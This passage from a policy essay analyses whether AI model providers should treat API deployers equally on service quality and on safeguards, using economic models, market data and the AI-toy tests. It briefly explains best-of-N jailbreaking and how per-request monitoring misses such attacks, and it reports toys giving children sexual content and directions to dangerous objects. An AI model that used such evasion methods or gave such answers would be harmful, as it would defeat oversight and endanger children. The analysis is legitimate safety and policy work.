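Trusted hardware is more practical. The chip isolates the running program and signs a statement of which program and model it has loaded, so the deployer has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. Cai and colleagues tested it on a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests. Total output fell by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Two deployers could compare their signed statements to confirm that they are using the same model, but the statements would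 not show whether the provider gave one deployer's requests lower priority.

A regulator could also require a provider to run its own products through the public API, as BT's retail staff had to use Openreach's systems, so that API delays and faults would affect the provider's products too. The provider might lose some of the speed it gains from shorter connections and shared storage, or have to offer the same advantages to everyone. The regulator would still need logs to check that the provider's account had no special priority. The rule would do little for a deployer who complained that another deployer got better terms.

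A shared API would do the most to put deployers on equal terms with the provider's own products. Logs backed by test accounts would also cover disputes between deployers. Neither needs new technology, so a regulator could start with both and later require signed statements from trusted hardware if it found that a provider had falsified its logs.

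## Would the duty help or harm competition?

Today, a nondiscrimination duty would probably make little difference to deployers that can easily change models, because a provider that serves them badly risks losing their business. It would matter more to deployers that depend on one model, and most of all if one provider pulled far ahead of the others. The harm it might do depends largely on how the law is drafted. A law that capped API prices would give providers a stronger motive to degrade the service they give rivals, and one that made every discount public could push prices up.

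### When does a supplier gain by harming its rivals?

A provider makes money from the requests its rivals send. Suppose programmers would pay $25 a month for an independent coding tool and $20 for the provider's own, and both cost the same to run. A provider with a monopoly would earn more by letting the independent tool win, because it could collect up to $5 more through its API charges. Farrell and Weiser (2002), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, call this principle "internalizing complementary efficiencies" (ICE). It implies that even a monopolist opens its platform to outsiders when that is efficient.

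Farrell and Weiser often find the argument from internalizing complementary efficiencies (ICE) persuasive, but they describe eight exceptions. One applies when a regulator holds down the price of the platform. The owner can't earn the platform's full value by selling access, so it tries to earn it by taking over the applications. They found no comparable list of reasons for a monopolist to open its platform too much, so a dominant provider is more likely to be too closed than too open.

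*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a company might raise a rival's costs instead of undercutting its prices. Undercutting loses money now in the hope of profit later, while raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately because the rival sells less or charges more. It can be profitable even if the rival survives. The tactic works if it raises the price the company can charge by more than it raises the company's own average cost, but it fails if customers can easily go elsewhere. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) adds that the company doesn't necessarily need market power in the usual sense.

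For a monopolist, Economides (1998), in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*, reached a much stronger result. The monopolist sells an input to its own subsidiary and to rivals at one price, but it can impose extra costs on the rivals through delays or poor quality. It collects nothing from these extra costs. Suppose the input costs $10 to make, a single rival pays $20 for it, and neither company has other costs. They sell identical products, and the retail price is $100 minus the number of units sold. Economides's equations then give these results:

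| Extra cost imposed on the rival, per unit | Retail price | Monopolist's profit on sales to the rival | Monopolist's profit on its own retail sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $43 | $233 | $1,111 | $1,344 |
| $10 | $47 | $167 | $1,344 | $1,511 |
| $35 | $55 | $0 | $2,025 | $2,025 |

The monopolist keeps gaining until its rivals sell nothing, and customers pay more throughout. Economides proves this for a wide range of demand conditions and finds it can hold even if the monopolist's subsidiary has higher costs than its rivals. But the rivals in the model have no other supplier and sell products identical to the monopolist's, whereas the leading coding tools have other suppliers and differ from one another.

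Results from other models are less certain. Mandy (2000), in *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg*, found that theory alone could not settle whether a monopolist with a regulated price would discriminate. US telephone data suggested that it would, unless policy counteracted the motive through penalties, separation of the two businesses or competition among suppliers. Sappington also cites some direct evidence from Reiffen and others (2000) and Zimmerman (2003), who found signs of such sabotage.

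A provider's incentive to sabotage a rival also depends on the form of sabotage. *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries* (Mandy and Sappington, 2007) finds that raising a rival's costs is usually profitable. Making the rival's product less attractive is often profitable when companies compete over how much to produce, but not when they compete on price. This is probably because a company with a worse product cuts its price, which hurts the supplier's own sales. Windsurf, for instance, discounted Gemini after losing most of its Claude capacity. An investigator might look at failed requests before slow answers, because failed requests that a deployer must resend raise its costs, while slower answers make its product less attractive.

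### A worked example

Suppose a deployer has 1,000 users, and the provider earns $4 a month in API profit from each. The provider slows its service to the deployer, and 100 users leave. Forty of them buy the provider's own product, which earns it $15 a month per customer, and the other 60 go elsewhere. Each month, the provider loses $400 in API profit but gains $600 from its own product, for a net gain of $200.

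However, the deployer may react by moving its other 900 users to a rival's model, which would cost the provider $3,600 a month. If p is the probability of this, the provider's expected monthly gain is:

200 − 3,600p

Degradation therefore pays only if p is below about 5.6%. The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Monthly gain if the deployer stays | Extra monthly loss if it leaves | Degradation pays if the risk of leaving is |
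|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $3,600 | Below 5.6% |
| Only 25 of the 100 buy the provider's product | −$25 | $3,600 | Never low enough |
| 60 of the 100 buy the provider's product | $500 | $3,600 | Below 13.9% |
| Milder degradation: 10 users leave and 4 buy the provider's product | $20 | $3,960 | Below 0.5% |
| The deployer can move only half its remaining users | $200 | $1,800 | Below 11.1% |
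| The provider's API profit is $1 per user | $500 | $900 | Below 55.6% |
| The provider can resell the freed capacity at the same profit | $600 | $0 | Any level |

The provider gains only if it wins more than 27% of the users who leave ($4 divided by $15). It is more likely to win that many if its product already leads the retail market and closely resembles the deployer's.

The row with $1 of API profit shows how a price cap could backfire. A regulator that cut the provider's API profit from $4 to $1 per user would lower the deployer's costs, but the provider would then have much less to lose by driving the deployer away. Sappington and Weisman (2005) note the same effect in *Self-Sabotage*: a supplier that earns enough from selling to its rivals may prefer not to harm them. A law that limits prices therefore needs stricter checks on quality than one that does not.

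Competition protects deployers least when chips are scarce. A provider with other customers waiting loses nothing when a deployer leaves, because it can sell them the same capacity. Rival providers may be short of chips too, so the deployer may be unable to switch.

Mild degradation is harder to notice, but it earns less. If it drives out only ten users, even a 1% risk of losing the deployer makes it unprofitable. Six months of undetected degradation in the original example would earn the provider $1,200, but if the deployer then found out and left, the provider would lose that much in about eleven days.

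Other deployers may also react. Suppose ten more companies of the same size use the provider's model, and the news gives each a 1% chance of leaving. That costs the provider an expected $400 a month, twice what it gained. The risk of this loss strongly deters an open cut-off but does little to deter a slowdown that nobody can prove.

### How easily can deployers leave?

Ramzanali and Rajan put spending on model APIs at $37 billion in 2025. Their source, Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, gives that figure for business spending on all generative AI, including finished applications, and $12.5 billion for model APIs. The mistake doesn't affect the argument for a duty, but it makes the market the duty would regulate look about three times as large as it is.

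Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 40% of that API spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its estimates rely partly on a survey of about 500 US decision-makers. If they are roughly right, the market scores more than 2,700 on the index competition authorities use to measure concentration, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. The 2023 US merger guidelines call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. In coding, Menlo puts Anthropic's share at 54%, so makers of coding tools may depend on one provider more than the overall figures suggest.

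Few customers switched providers as Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI. In a mid-2025 Menlo survey of 150 technical leaders, 11% had switched providers in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Anthropic could still overtake OpenAI because total spending was growing so fast that new projects mattered more than old ones. A deployer with an established product may therefore find it harder to switch than the changes in market share suggest.

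Many companies avoid the problem by using several models. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. It also found that switching was becoming harder as companies built agents, which carry out long tasks and need careful instructions for each step. Both surveys included companies that buy AI for their own staff, so they are only a rough guide to businesses that resell it. Cursor, which relied little on OpenAI's models, was unusually well protected.

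Model prices have fallen sharply. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and charges $10 for GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model. In November 2025, Anthropic cut the price of Opus, then its largest model, from $15 to $5. Competition probably contributed, but running models has also become cheaper, so lower prices don't show that providers' profit margins have shrunk. Deployers' bills may not be falling either, since an agent can use many times more tokens than a chatbot.

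Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, protect deployers in a different way, because a deployer can run one on rented chips and the model's developer can't later slow it down or take it away. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Menlo estimated that open-weight models made up only 11% of business use in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. On OpenRouter, they reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025, according to a study by OpenRouter and a16z. OpenRouter attracts independent developers who compare prices, so its users are probably more willing to switch models than large companies are. Open-weight models limit how badly a provider can treat a deployer, but only if the deployer's customers would accept a somewhat weaker model.

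Competition among several providers may not be enough to keep API prices low. Bourreau, Hombert and colleagues (2010), in *Upstream Competition between Vertically Integrated Firms*, modelled suppliers that also sell retail products and found that input prices may stay above cost even when the suppliers offer identical inputs and compete on price. A supplier that profits from a deployer has less reason to compete hard for the deployer's users. Its rivals benefit from this restraint in the retail market, so they may not undercut its API price. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell both APIs and applications, so the same could happen with foundation models.

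### Barnett's case for waiting

*A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) makes the most detailed argument against early action. Barnett thinks regulators are trying to prevent offences that may never happen, and points out that leading technology companies can lose their position quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did in mobile phones after the iPhone and Android arrived. Barnett expects open-weight models to put similar pressure on closed ones.

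Most of the article concerns partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, which Barnett sees as a sensible division of labour in which one company supplies money and computing power and the other supplies the research. These partnerships have also become less exclusive. OpenAI first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, and in October it gave that up too. Barnett warns that if regulators obstruct such deals, only companies rich enough to do everything themselves can develop leading models.

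This is a good argument against banning partnerships, but it has little bearing on API terms. OpenAI's freedom to buy computing power from Oracle doesn't determine whether a legal startup gets the same service as Harvey. The argument does apply to the part of the Vanderbilt draft that forbids a provider to favour companies it has invested in. When OpenAI launched its startup fund in 2021, it promised the fund's companies early access to new systems. The draft would probably force OpenAI to end that benefit or offer it to similar startups. Competitors of the fund's companies would gain, but providers would have one less reason to invest in startups.

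Barnett is less convincing on how easily new providers can enter the market. Barnett treats the billions invested in model developers as a sign that the need for capital doesn't keep newcomers out, but also says that OpenAI might not have entered without a partner like Microsoft. If so, a new provider is unlikely to appear just because existing ones treat deployers badly, and deployers must rely on the few there are.

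Waiting can also mean that help comes too late, as Barnett's own example shows. Barnett accepts that the US government had a coherent case against Microsoft for obstructing Netscape, which made a competing web browser. By the time an appeals court upheld the main part of that case in 2001, Netscape had already sold itself to AOL. A rule that applied from the start might have helped Netscape.

Barnett is right that harm to one competitor isn't the same as harm to competition. Blocking a supplier's tactics against a rival helps consumers only if the rival is at least as efficient as the supplier. Otherwise, consumers pay to keep a worse company in business. Unlike a duty that guaranteed every deployer a profit margin, a nondiscrimination duty largely avoids this problem, because a deployer with a poor product would still lose customers to better products.

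Market shares in applications also matter. Barnett cites figures giving ChatGPT about 75% of the US chatbot market in December 2025 and Gemini almost 6%. In the worked example, a provider with such a large share would probably win many of the users who left a rival chatbot. OpenAI may therefore gain more from weakening a chatbot built on its model than from weakening a coding tool, even though its share of API spending is only 27%.

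### Would stronger competition between deployers help their users?

Equal terms would probably make deployers compete harder with each other, because none could rely on a better deal from the provider. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled whether such competition benefits consumers. In their model, one provider serves two deployers that pay to fine-tune its model, which means training it further on their own data. Demand for deployer i's product is:

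dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θₚ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)

Here p is the price, q is the quality, and j is the other deployer. The two θ terms measure how readily customers move to the cheaper or the better product. Quality starts at the level of the provider's basic model and rises with the amount of fine-tuning data a deployer uses. The provider sets its prices first, then the deployers choose how much to fine-tune, and then they set their own prices.

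Fiercer price competition leads deployers to charge less, but they also earn less from each improvement, so they have less reason to fine-tune. The provider partly offsets this by making fine-tuning cheaper. Consumers gain overall if computing and data preparation are expensive, and lose if both are cheap. Fiercer competition on quality always benefits consumers, but it lowers deployers' profits and raises the provider's.

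In the model, the provider charges both deployers the same prices and sells no product of its own, so the model doesn't test a nondiscrimination duty. But its results suggest that consumers could benefit from more competition without deployers earning higher profits. A provider could respond to a duty by changing its prices for everyone, which the Vanderbilt draft would allow.

The paper's policy advice is less reliable than its formal results. Qian and colleagues recommend encouraging price competition in markets such as online shopping, where data is easy to prepare. But their first proposition implies the opposite, because price competition is more likely to hurt consumers when data costs are low. The result also matters less for the many deployers that use a standard model with their own instructions and never pay for fine-tuning.

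### What happened when regulators imposed similar duties?

The best evidence comes from broadband, where regulators made telephone companies lease their lines to rivals. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015), in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, compared local exchange areas across the UK between 2005 and 2009, as rivals entered some areas but not others. Entry increased broadband subscriptions in the early years, but stopped doing so once most households that wanted broadband had it. It continued to raise speeds, because the new companies offered faster connections than BT. Competition from cable companies, which had their own networks, increased both subscriptions and speeds.

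The results are worse for investment. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, followed more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years. Stricter access rules were associated with less investment, both by individual companies and in the industry as a whole. Regulators also tended to grant more access where the established company had invested more, so a company could expect its investment to bring further access obligations.

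In 2003, the FCC stopped requiring telephone companies to share lines for broadband. *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation* (Hazlett and Caliskan, 2008) found that by the end of 2006, telephone companies had about 65% more broadband subscribers than the earlier trend predicted. But the prediction was a straight line, and demand for broadband was accelerating, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

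The British and European findings are compatible, because sharing a network can improve current service while weakening the incentive to build new networks. That incentive would probably weaken less for AI providers under a rule like the Vanderbilt draft. The telephone rules also controlled the price of access, often tying it to cost, whereas a model provider could still set a price that covered the cost of training. The rule would mainly reduce the extra profit a provider makes by favouring its own applications.

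The evidence on net neutrality is more disputed. *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (Briglauer et al., 2023) analysed 32 OECD countries and found that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre networks by 22–25%. *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* (Hooton, 2020) found no effect on investment from the US rules of 2010 and 2015. Hooton had been chief economist of a trade association that represented internet companies and supported the rules. When the FCC restored net neutrality in 2024, it considered the research on investment inconclusive.

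The study by Briglauer and colleagues covers more countries, but many of them are EU members that adopted the same net neutrality rules at the same time. Anything else that affected European investment in those years could look like an effect of the rules. A model provider under the Vanderbilt draft would also give up less revenue than a broadband company under net neutrality, because it could still charge for faster service.

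### Uniform prices and easier collusion

A duty to treat customers alike makes each discount more expensive. Suppose a provider charges 20 similar deployers $10 per million tokens, which cost it $4 to supply. Another deployer of the same size would switch from a rival's model for $8. If the provider can give the discount to that deployer alone, it earns $4 on every million tokens the new customer buys. If it must charge everyone $8, it also earns $2 less per million tokens from each of the other 20, so it ends up $36 worse off for every million tokens that each customer buys. It will probably refuse the discount, and the rival will have less reason to cut its own price.

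Economists disagree about whether banning suppliers from charging business customers different prices would help overall. In *Input price discrimination (bans), entry and welfare*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Haucap and Wey show that three older theories in favour of bans are unreliable once new companies can enter the market. A supplier may offer a weak newcomer a low price to get it started, and a ban can keep that newcomer out.

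Inderst and Valletti (2006), in *Price Discrimination in Input Markets*, found that more efficient buyers get lower prices when buyers can switch suppliers. A ban on price discrimination removes this reward and can weaken buyers' motive to cut costs. Herweg and Mueller (2011), in *Price Discrimination in Input Markets*, report that most theory finds bans harmful when contracts include quantity discounts. But in their own model, where the supplier doesn't know its buyers' costs, a ban often helps.

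These models mostly concern price. They do not justify secretly slowing one deployer's service, which earns the provider no revenue and wastes some of what the deployer pays for. A supplier may do this even if it has no product of its own to protect. *Input Price Discrimination, Access Pricing, and Bypass* examines a supplier that can choose the quality of access for each of several identical customers, and finds that the supplier may treat them unequally. A rule that allowed negotiated prices but required equal speed, usage limits and model versions would avoid much of the harm that economists attribute to bans on price discrimination.

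Publishing prices creates a separate danger, because providers can see each other's discounts and match them. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices customers actually paid for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that publication had helped the companies avoid undercutting each other.

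AI models differ from one another more than concrete does, and new releases would disrupt any tacit agreement on prices. But the Vanderbilt draft would have providers publish their discounts as well as their list prices, in a market where three companies receive nearly 90% of the spending. Congress could reduce the risk of such an agreement by requiring providers to give private contracts to a regulator instead. A deployer that suspected discrimination could then ask the regulator to compare its contract with others.

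### Worse service for everyone, or none

A provider could also obey a parity rule by making its API worse for itself and its rivals alike. Sappington and Weisman call this "self-sabotage" and show that it can pay if the rivals suffer more. In their simplest case, a supplier faces one rival, demand is linear, and the supplier sells the input at cost. Self-sabotage pays if the rival's marginal cost rises by more than this multiple of the supplier's own increase:

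(2 − θ²) / θ

θ measures how similar the two products are, on a scale from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.5, the rival's cost must rise 3.5 times as much as the supplier's. At θ = 0.9, 1.3 times is enough.

A provider that designs its coding tool to reuse earlier processing could let the cost of new processing rise for everyone, knowing that independent tools need more of it. But given the multiple, this tactic is expensive unless the products are very similar, so a parity rule would still make harming a rival less attractive than it would be without one.

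Finally, a provider could close its API and keep its model for its own products. In the worked example, suppose the deployer has no other model to use, so all 1,000 users lose their tool and 400 buy the provider's. The provider gains $6,000 a month and gives up $4,000, so closing the API is profitable. If the deployer can move to a rival model, most of its users stay, and the provider loses nearly all of the $4,000 and gains very little.

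Competition currently discourages providers from closing their APIs. Under the duty, a provider that shut out its competitors would also have to turn away other customers, such as banks and hospitals, to avoid discriminating between outsiders. A provider is more likely to keep each new model to itself for a few months and then release it to everyone on the same day. The Vanderbilt draft might allow this, because its treatment of in-house products is unclear.

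A duty that applied only to dominant providers would spare the rest from these costs, but it would cover the companies most likely to profit from closing their APIs. To keep those APIs open, the law would also need to impose a duty to deal. That duty would need some limit on prices to be effective, and a strict limit would again give providers a motive to degrade service.

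## Should deployers get the same safeguards and monitoring as the provider's own products?

The law should let every deployer use the safeguards a provider has built for its own products, but it should not require identical safeguards, because different products need different ones. It should also set minimum safeguards that no deployer can remove, with stricter requirements for products aimed at children.

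### Which protections come with the model?

A provider's own app has several layers of protection. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and hidden instructions guide its behavior in a particular product. Separate programs called filters, or classifiers, examine requests and answers and can block them. Some apps also check users' ages and direct people in crisis towards help. The provider can also review an account's activity over days or weeks to find misuse that no single request reveals.

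Filters can matter as much as training. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable to the public and Mythos only to approved partners.

The table shows who supplies each layer for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The last column covers only Claude, which customers can also buy through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

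| Layer | Provider's own app | API | Claude through a cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Provider | Provider | Anthropic |
| Hidden instructions | Provider | Mostly the deployer | Mostly the deployer |
| Filters for dangerous biology and cyberattacks | Provider | Provider | Anthropic, at least for its most capable models |
| Filters suited to the product's users | Provider | Deployer, sometimes with the provider's tools | Deployer |
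| Age checks and crisis support | Provider | Deployer | Deployer |
| Review of whole accounts | Provider | Provider, unless a contract limits it | Automated review of the most capable models, unless a contract limits it |

Providers apply their protections against the most dangerous uses almost everywhere. OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT, in Codex and through the API, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the storage and review rules for the company's most capable models "follow the model" onto all three clouds.

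Protections that depend on knowing who the user is are mostly limited to the provider's own apps. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. Since September 2025, a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager can also get an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of serious distress. OpenAI could not easily send such alerts for a deployer's users, because it doesn't know who they are or whom to contact.

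Deployers get tools and advice instead. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* offers a free filter and recommends that deployers test their products against hostile users and require people to log in. It says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. OpenAI has also published teen safety policies for developers to adapt, but says they do not reflect all of its internal safeguards. Anthropic asks organisations that serve minors to add measures such as age verification, because those organisations know best how people use their products. According to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors.

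The providers' own apps do not always set a high standard. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), which examines age checks in consumer chatbots, notes that providers' bans on children take effect only once the provider knows a user's age.

### Why monitoring differs

Some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. A provider that examines each request separately and then deletes it may never recognize that they are related.

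In its own app, a provider can link requests from the same user through that user's account, but through the API it may see only the deployer's account. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a scrambled code that stays the same for each user without revealing their name.

Without identifiers for individual users, a few users can put a deployer's whole business at risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if a deployer's requests repeatedly look dangerous, it first gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the whole organisation's access to GPT-5. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can ban the offenders without affecting other users.

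OpenAI can use identifiers to block a single user of a deployer's product, but it says it cannot currently unblock one. A deployer could therefore lose a customer permanently because of a mistaken block, while the person OpenAI meant to stop might open a new account with the deployer. Equal treatment should at least mean that if ChatGPT's users can get a mistaken block reversed, a deployer's users can too.

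Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their data. OpenAI normally keeps API requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It lets approved customers opt out, but makes them responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. Even then, it scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected examples for manual review. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety filters under its zero data retention contracts. Its consumer plans are not eligible for these contracts, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, so Anthropic monitors a deployer with such a contract less than someone who uses the Claude app.

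Anthropic narrowed this difference on 9 June 2026 by requiring at least 30 days' data storage for its most capable models on every platform, including the three clouds. Data from customers who buy through Amazon Bedrock or Google stays in those companies' systems.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using the models on these terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, describes a compromise. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems search it for patterns. Alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff decide how to respond. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI would learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but could not read the underlying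 conversation unless the customer chose to share it.

These systems would let providers monitor deployers more like their own apps, without reading their customers' work. But the interim arrangements may create a new inequality. Until its system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible companies use some of the restricted models internally without data storage. It says "certain products built on Claude" may also offer this option to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. A coding tool without such an agreement could lose a bank's business to a competitor that has one. A nondiscrimination duty would require Anthropic to justify treating the two tools differently.

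### The AI teddy bear

In November 2025, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund reported its tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One of the toys was Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another company's model.

When running GPT-4o, Kumma explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags in a house. In short conversations about sex or drugs, it usually gave a little information and changed the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced topics the researcher had not mentioned. It also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, but only when running a model from the French company Mistral, so a duty that applied only to OpenAI would not have prevented those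 instructions.

The researchers also tested two other toys, Curio's Grok (unrelated to xAI's model) and Miko 3, which behaved better. At least three of the four toys PIRG bought seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology, although Curio and Miko did not make clear which models they used. Miko 3 seemed to retain little of each conversation, which made it less engaging but gave users less opportunity to gradually weaken its safeguards. A deployer's design can therefore greatly affect safety, even if a less careful competitor uses the same provider.

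PIRG's results do not show whether ChatGPT would have been safer than the toy, because PIRG did not set out to compare the same model in both. To find out, a researcher would have to hold the same long conversations with each, using the same model version and stated age. The difference might be small, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

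OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of the report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Futurism reported that FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and began a safety audit. OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules on minors apply to every developer that uses its API, and that it monitors and enforces them. But OpenAI acted only after a consumer group bought the bear and talked to it. A provider that doesn't know a conversation about sex comes from a toy may mistake it for an adult's.

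FoloToy soon resumed sales. According to Futurism, PIRG found similar problems in December 2025 in the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy sold for children aged three and up that its maker says runs on GPT-4o mini.

In March 2026, PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five companies. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, and that only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. It also found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use Google's Gemini, despite Google's ban. FoloToy was still advertising an OpenAI model, though OpenAI said the company's access remained revoked.

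PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the Alilo bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, and the GoLabs AI Panda failed too. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The improvement could have come from FoloToy's own filters, a different model or both, but it shows that a toymaker can sell a much safer product than the original Kumma.

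### Three possible duties

A law on equal safeguards could take at least three forms:

- **Identical safeguards.** The provider gives every deployer's product the same protections as its own, at the same settings.
- **An equal offer.** The provider lets every deployer use the safeguards it has built for its own products, on the same terms, but a deployer may decline them.
- **A minimum.** Some safeguards apply to every deployer, and no contract can remove them.

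Applying the provider's own safeguards would work badly for an AI toy. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, so it has no product for small children that a toymaker could copy settings from. ChatGPT's rules for teenagers would be too permissive for a three-year-old, and its age limit would ban the toy. A ban might be sensible, but a legislature should adopt it openly, not as a side effect of requiring equal treatment.

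The safeguards and monitoring in a provider's consumer app would not suit every deployer. A hospital's doctors need frank answers about overdoses and sexual injuries, and an age check is useless when every user is an employee. If the provider stored the hospital's conversations as it stores those in its own app, the hospital might have to break its privacy commitments or stop using the model. A security firm would fare worst, because the app's filters would block some of its ordinary work.

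An equal offer would suit the hospital, which could take the provider's best filter against stolen passwords, decline the age checks and keep the monitoring data in its own cloud. A small deployer would also save the cost of building protections that the provider already has. OpenAI would have to offer deployers the internal teen safeguards that it left out of its published policies. It could run them as a service without publishing how they work, which would give attackers less help in evading them.

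But offering deployers the same safeguards would not necessarily have made Kumma safer. OpenAI already offered developers tools to detect harmful content, and Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers were using them. A careless deployer can decline a safeguard because it costs money or makes the product less entertaining. An attacker posing as a security firm would decline the filters too, so the provider would still need to vet customers who ask it to remove them.

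A minimum set of safeguards would deal with careless deployers only if it took account of a product's users. A rule that blocked help with weapons and child sexual abuse material for everyone would not have stopped the toy Kumma from discussing adult sexual practices, because adults can lawfully ask about them. For toys, the minimum would have to exclude sexual content and directions for finding dangerous objects, and require tests in conversations as long as an hour. The provider would also have to ask each new customer whether its product was for children, as Anthropic already does. Some toymakers would lie, but they would then be breaking a specific promise to the provider.

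Even under a narrow minimum, OpenAI's image scan could mistake the hospital's medical photograph of a child for abuse material, and OpenAI staff would then review a patient's picture. Protecting children from abuse probably justifies this risk, but the hospital should know about it in advance. For the security firm, the minimum could require review of whole accounts without blocking every discussion of attacks.

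Requiring providers to offer deployers equal safeguards and setting a minimum level of safeguards would work better together than either would alone. The minimum would protect people whose deployer doesn't care about safety, and the equal offer would stop a provider from reserving its best protections for its own products. Neither would cover a toymaker that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers, so a legislature would have to regulate the toy itself.

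### Cost

Storage is cheap. If a hospital sends 100,000 requests a day and keeps each 50-kilobyte exchange for 30 days, it stores 150 gigabytes, which would cost $3 a month at 2 cents a gigabyte. Anthropic charges nothing for its new monitoring system, although the customer's cloud company charges for storing and moving the data.

Reviewing alerts costs much more. If the system flags one exchange in 1,000 and each flagged exchange takes five minutes to check, the hospital needs more than eight hours of staff time a day. Under ordinary monitoring, the provider's reviewers do this work, but a customer that wants to keep its data private has to do it itself. A large bank already employs people who can do this, but a start-up may not. An equal offer would therefore help small deployers more if the provider also offered to review their alerts.

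### Privacy

A provider that competes with a deployer learns little it could use to copy the deployer's product if it can see only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems therefore weaken the argument that a deployer must choose between confidentiality and having its whole account reviewed.

Alerts that go only to the customer work better for catching a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password than a dishonest deployer, because a company that is itself misusing the model would be reviewing its own conduct. A minimum standard could require that the provider receive at least a basic signal about the most serious risks, as it does under OpenAI's system.

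OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw no-storage terms for particular customers and models, after written notice, when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A provider could misuse such a power to make a rival's product less attractive to banks and hospitals. A nondiscrimination duty should therefore require the provider to show a regulator the evidence that led it to single out one customer.

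### False refusals

Filters also block harmless requests. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 100,000 daily requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but also blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. It would block nine or ten harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so 98% of blocked requests would be harmless.

The same error rate would do far less damage in a toy, where a mistaken refusal usually only changes the subject. This is another reason to let deployers adjust filters above the minimum. Comparing refusal rates, as Besanson and Celani propose, could help show whether a provider was applying the required minimum filter more strictly to its rivals than to itself.

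### A single point of failure

If every deployer relied on the same filter, an attacker who found a way past it could use the same trick on all of them. Suppose the provider's filter misses 5 harmful requests in 100 and a deployer's own filter misses 20 in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 in 100 gets past both. If the deployer drops its own filter because the law already requires the provider's, 5 in 100 get through. In practice, two filters often share some weaknesses, so the second one adds less protection than in this example, but it still helps.

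The danger is greatest under a rule requiring identical safeguards, which might forbid deployers to add their own. A minimum standard lets them add more, though some will treat the minimum as enough. A regulator could discourage this by testing finished products, as PIRG did, instead of only checking that the provider's filter is on.

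## When does safety justify treating deployers differently?

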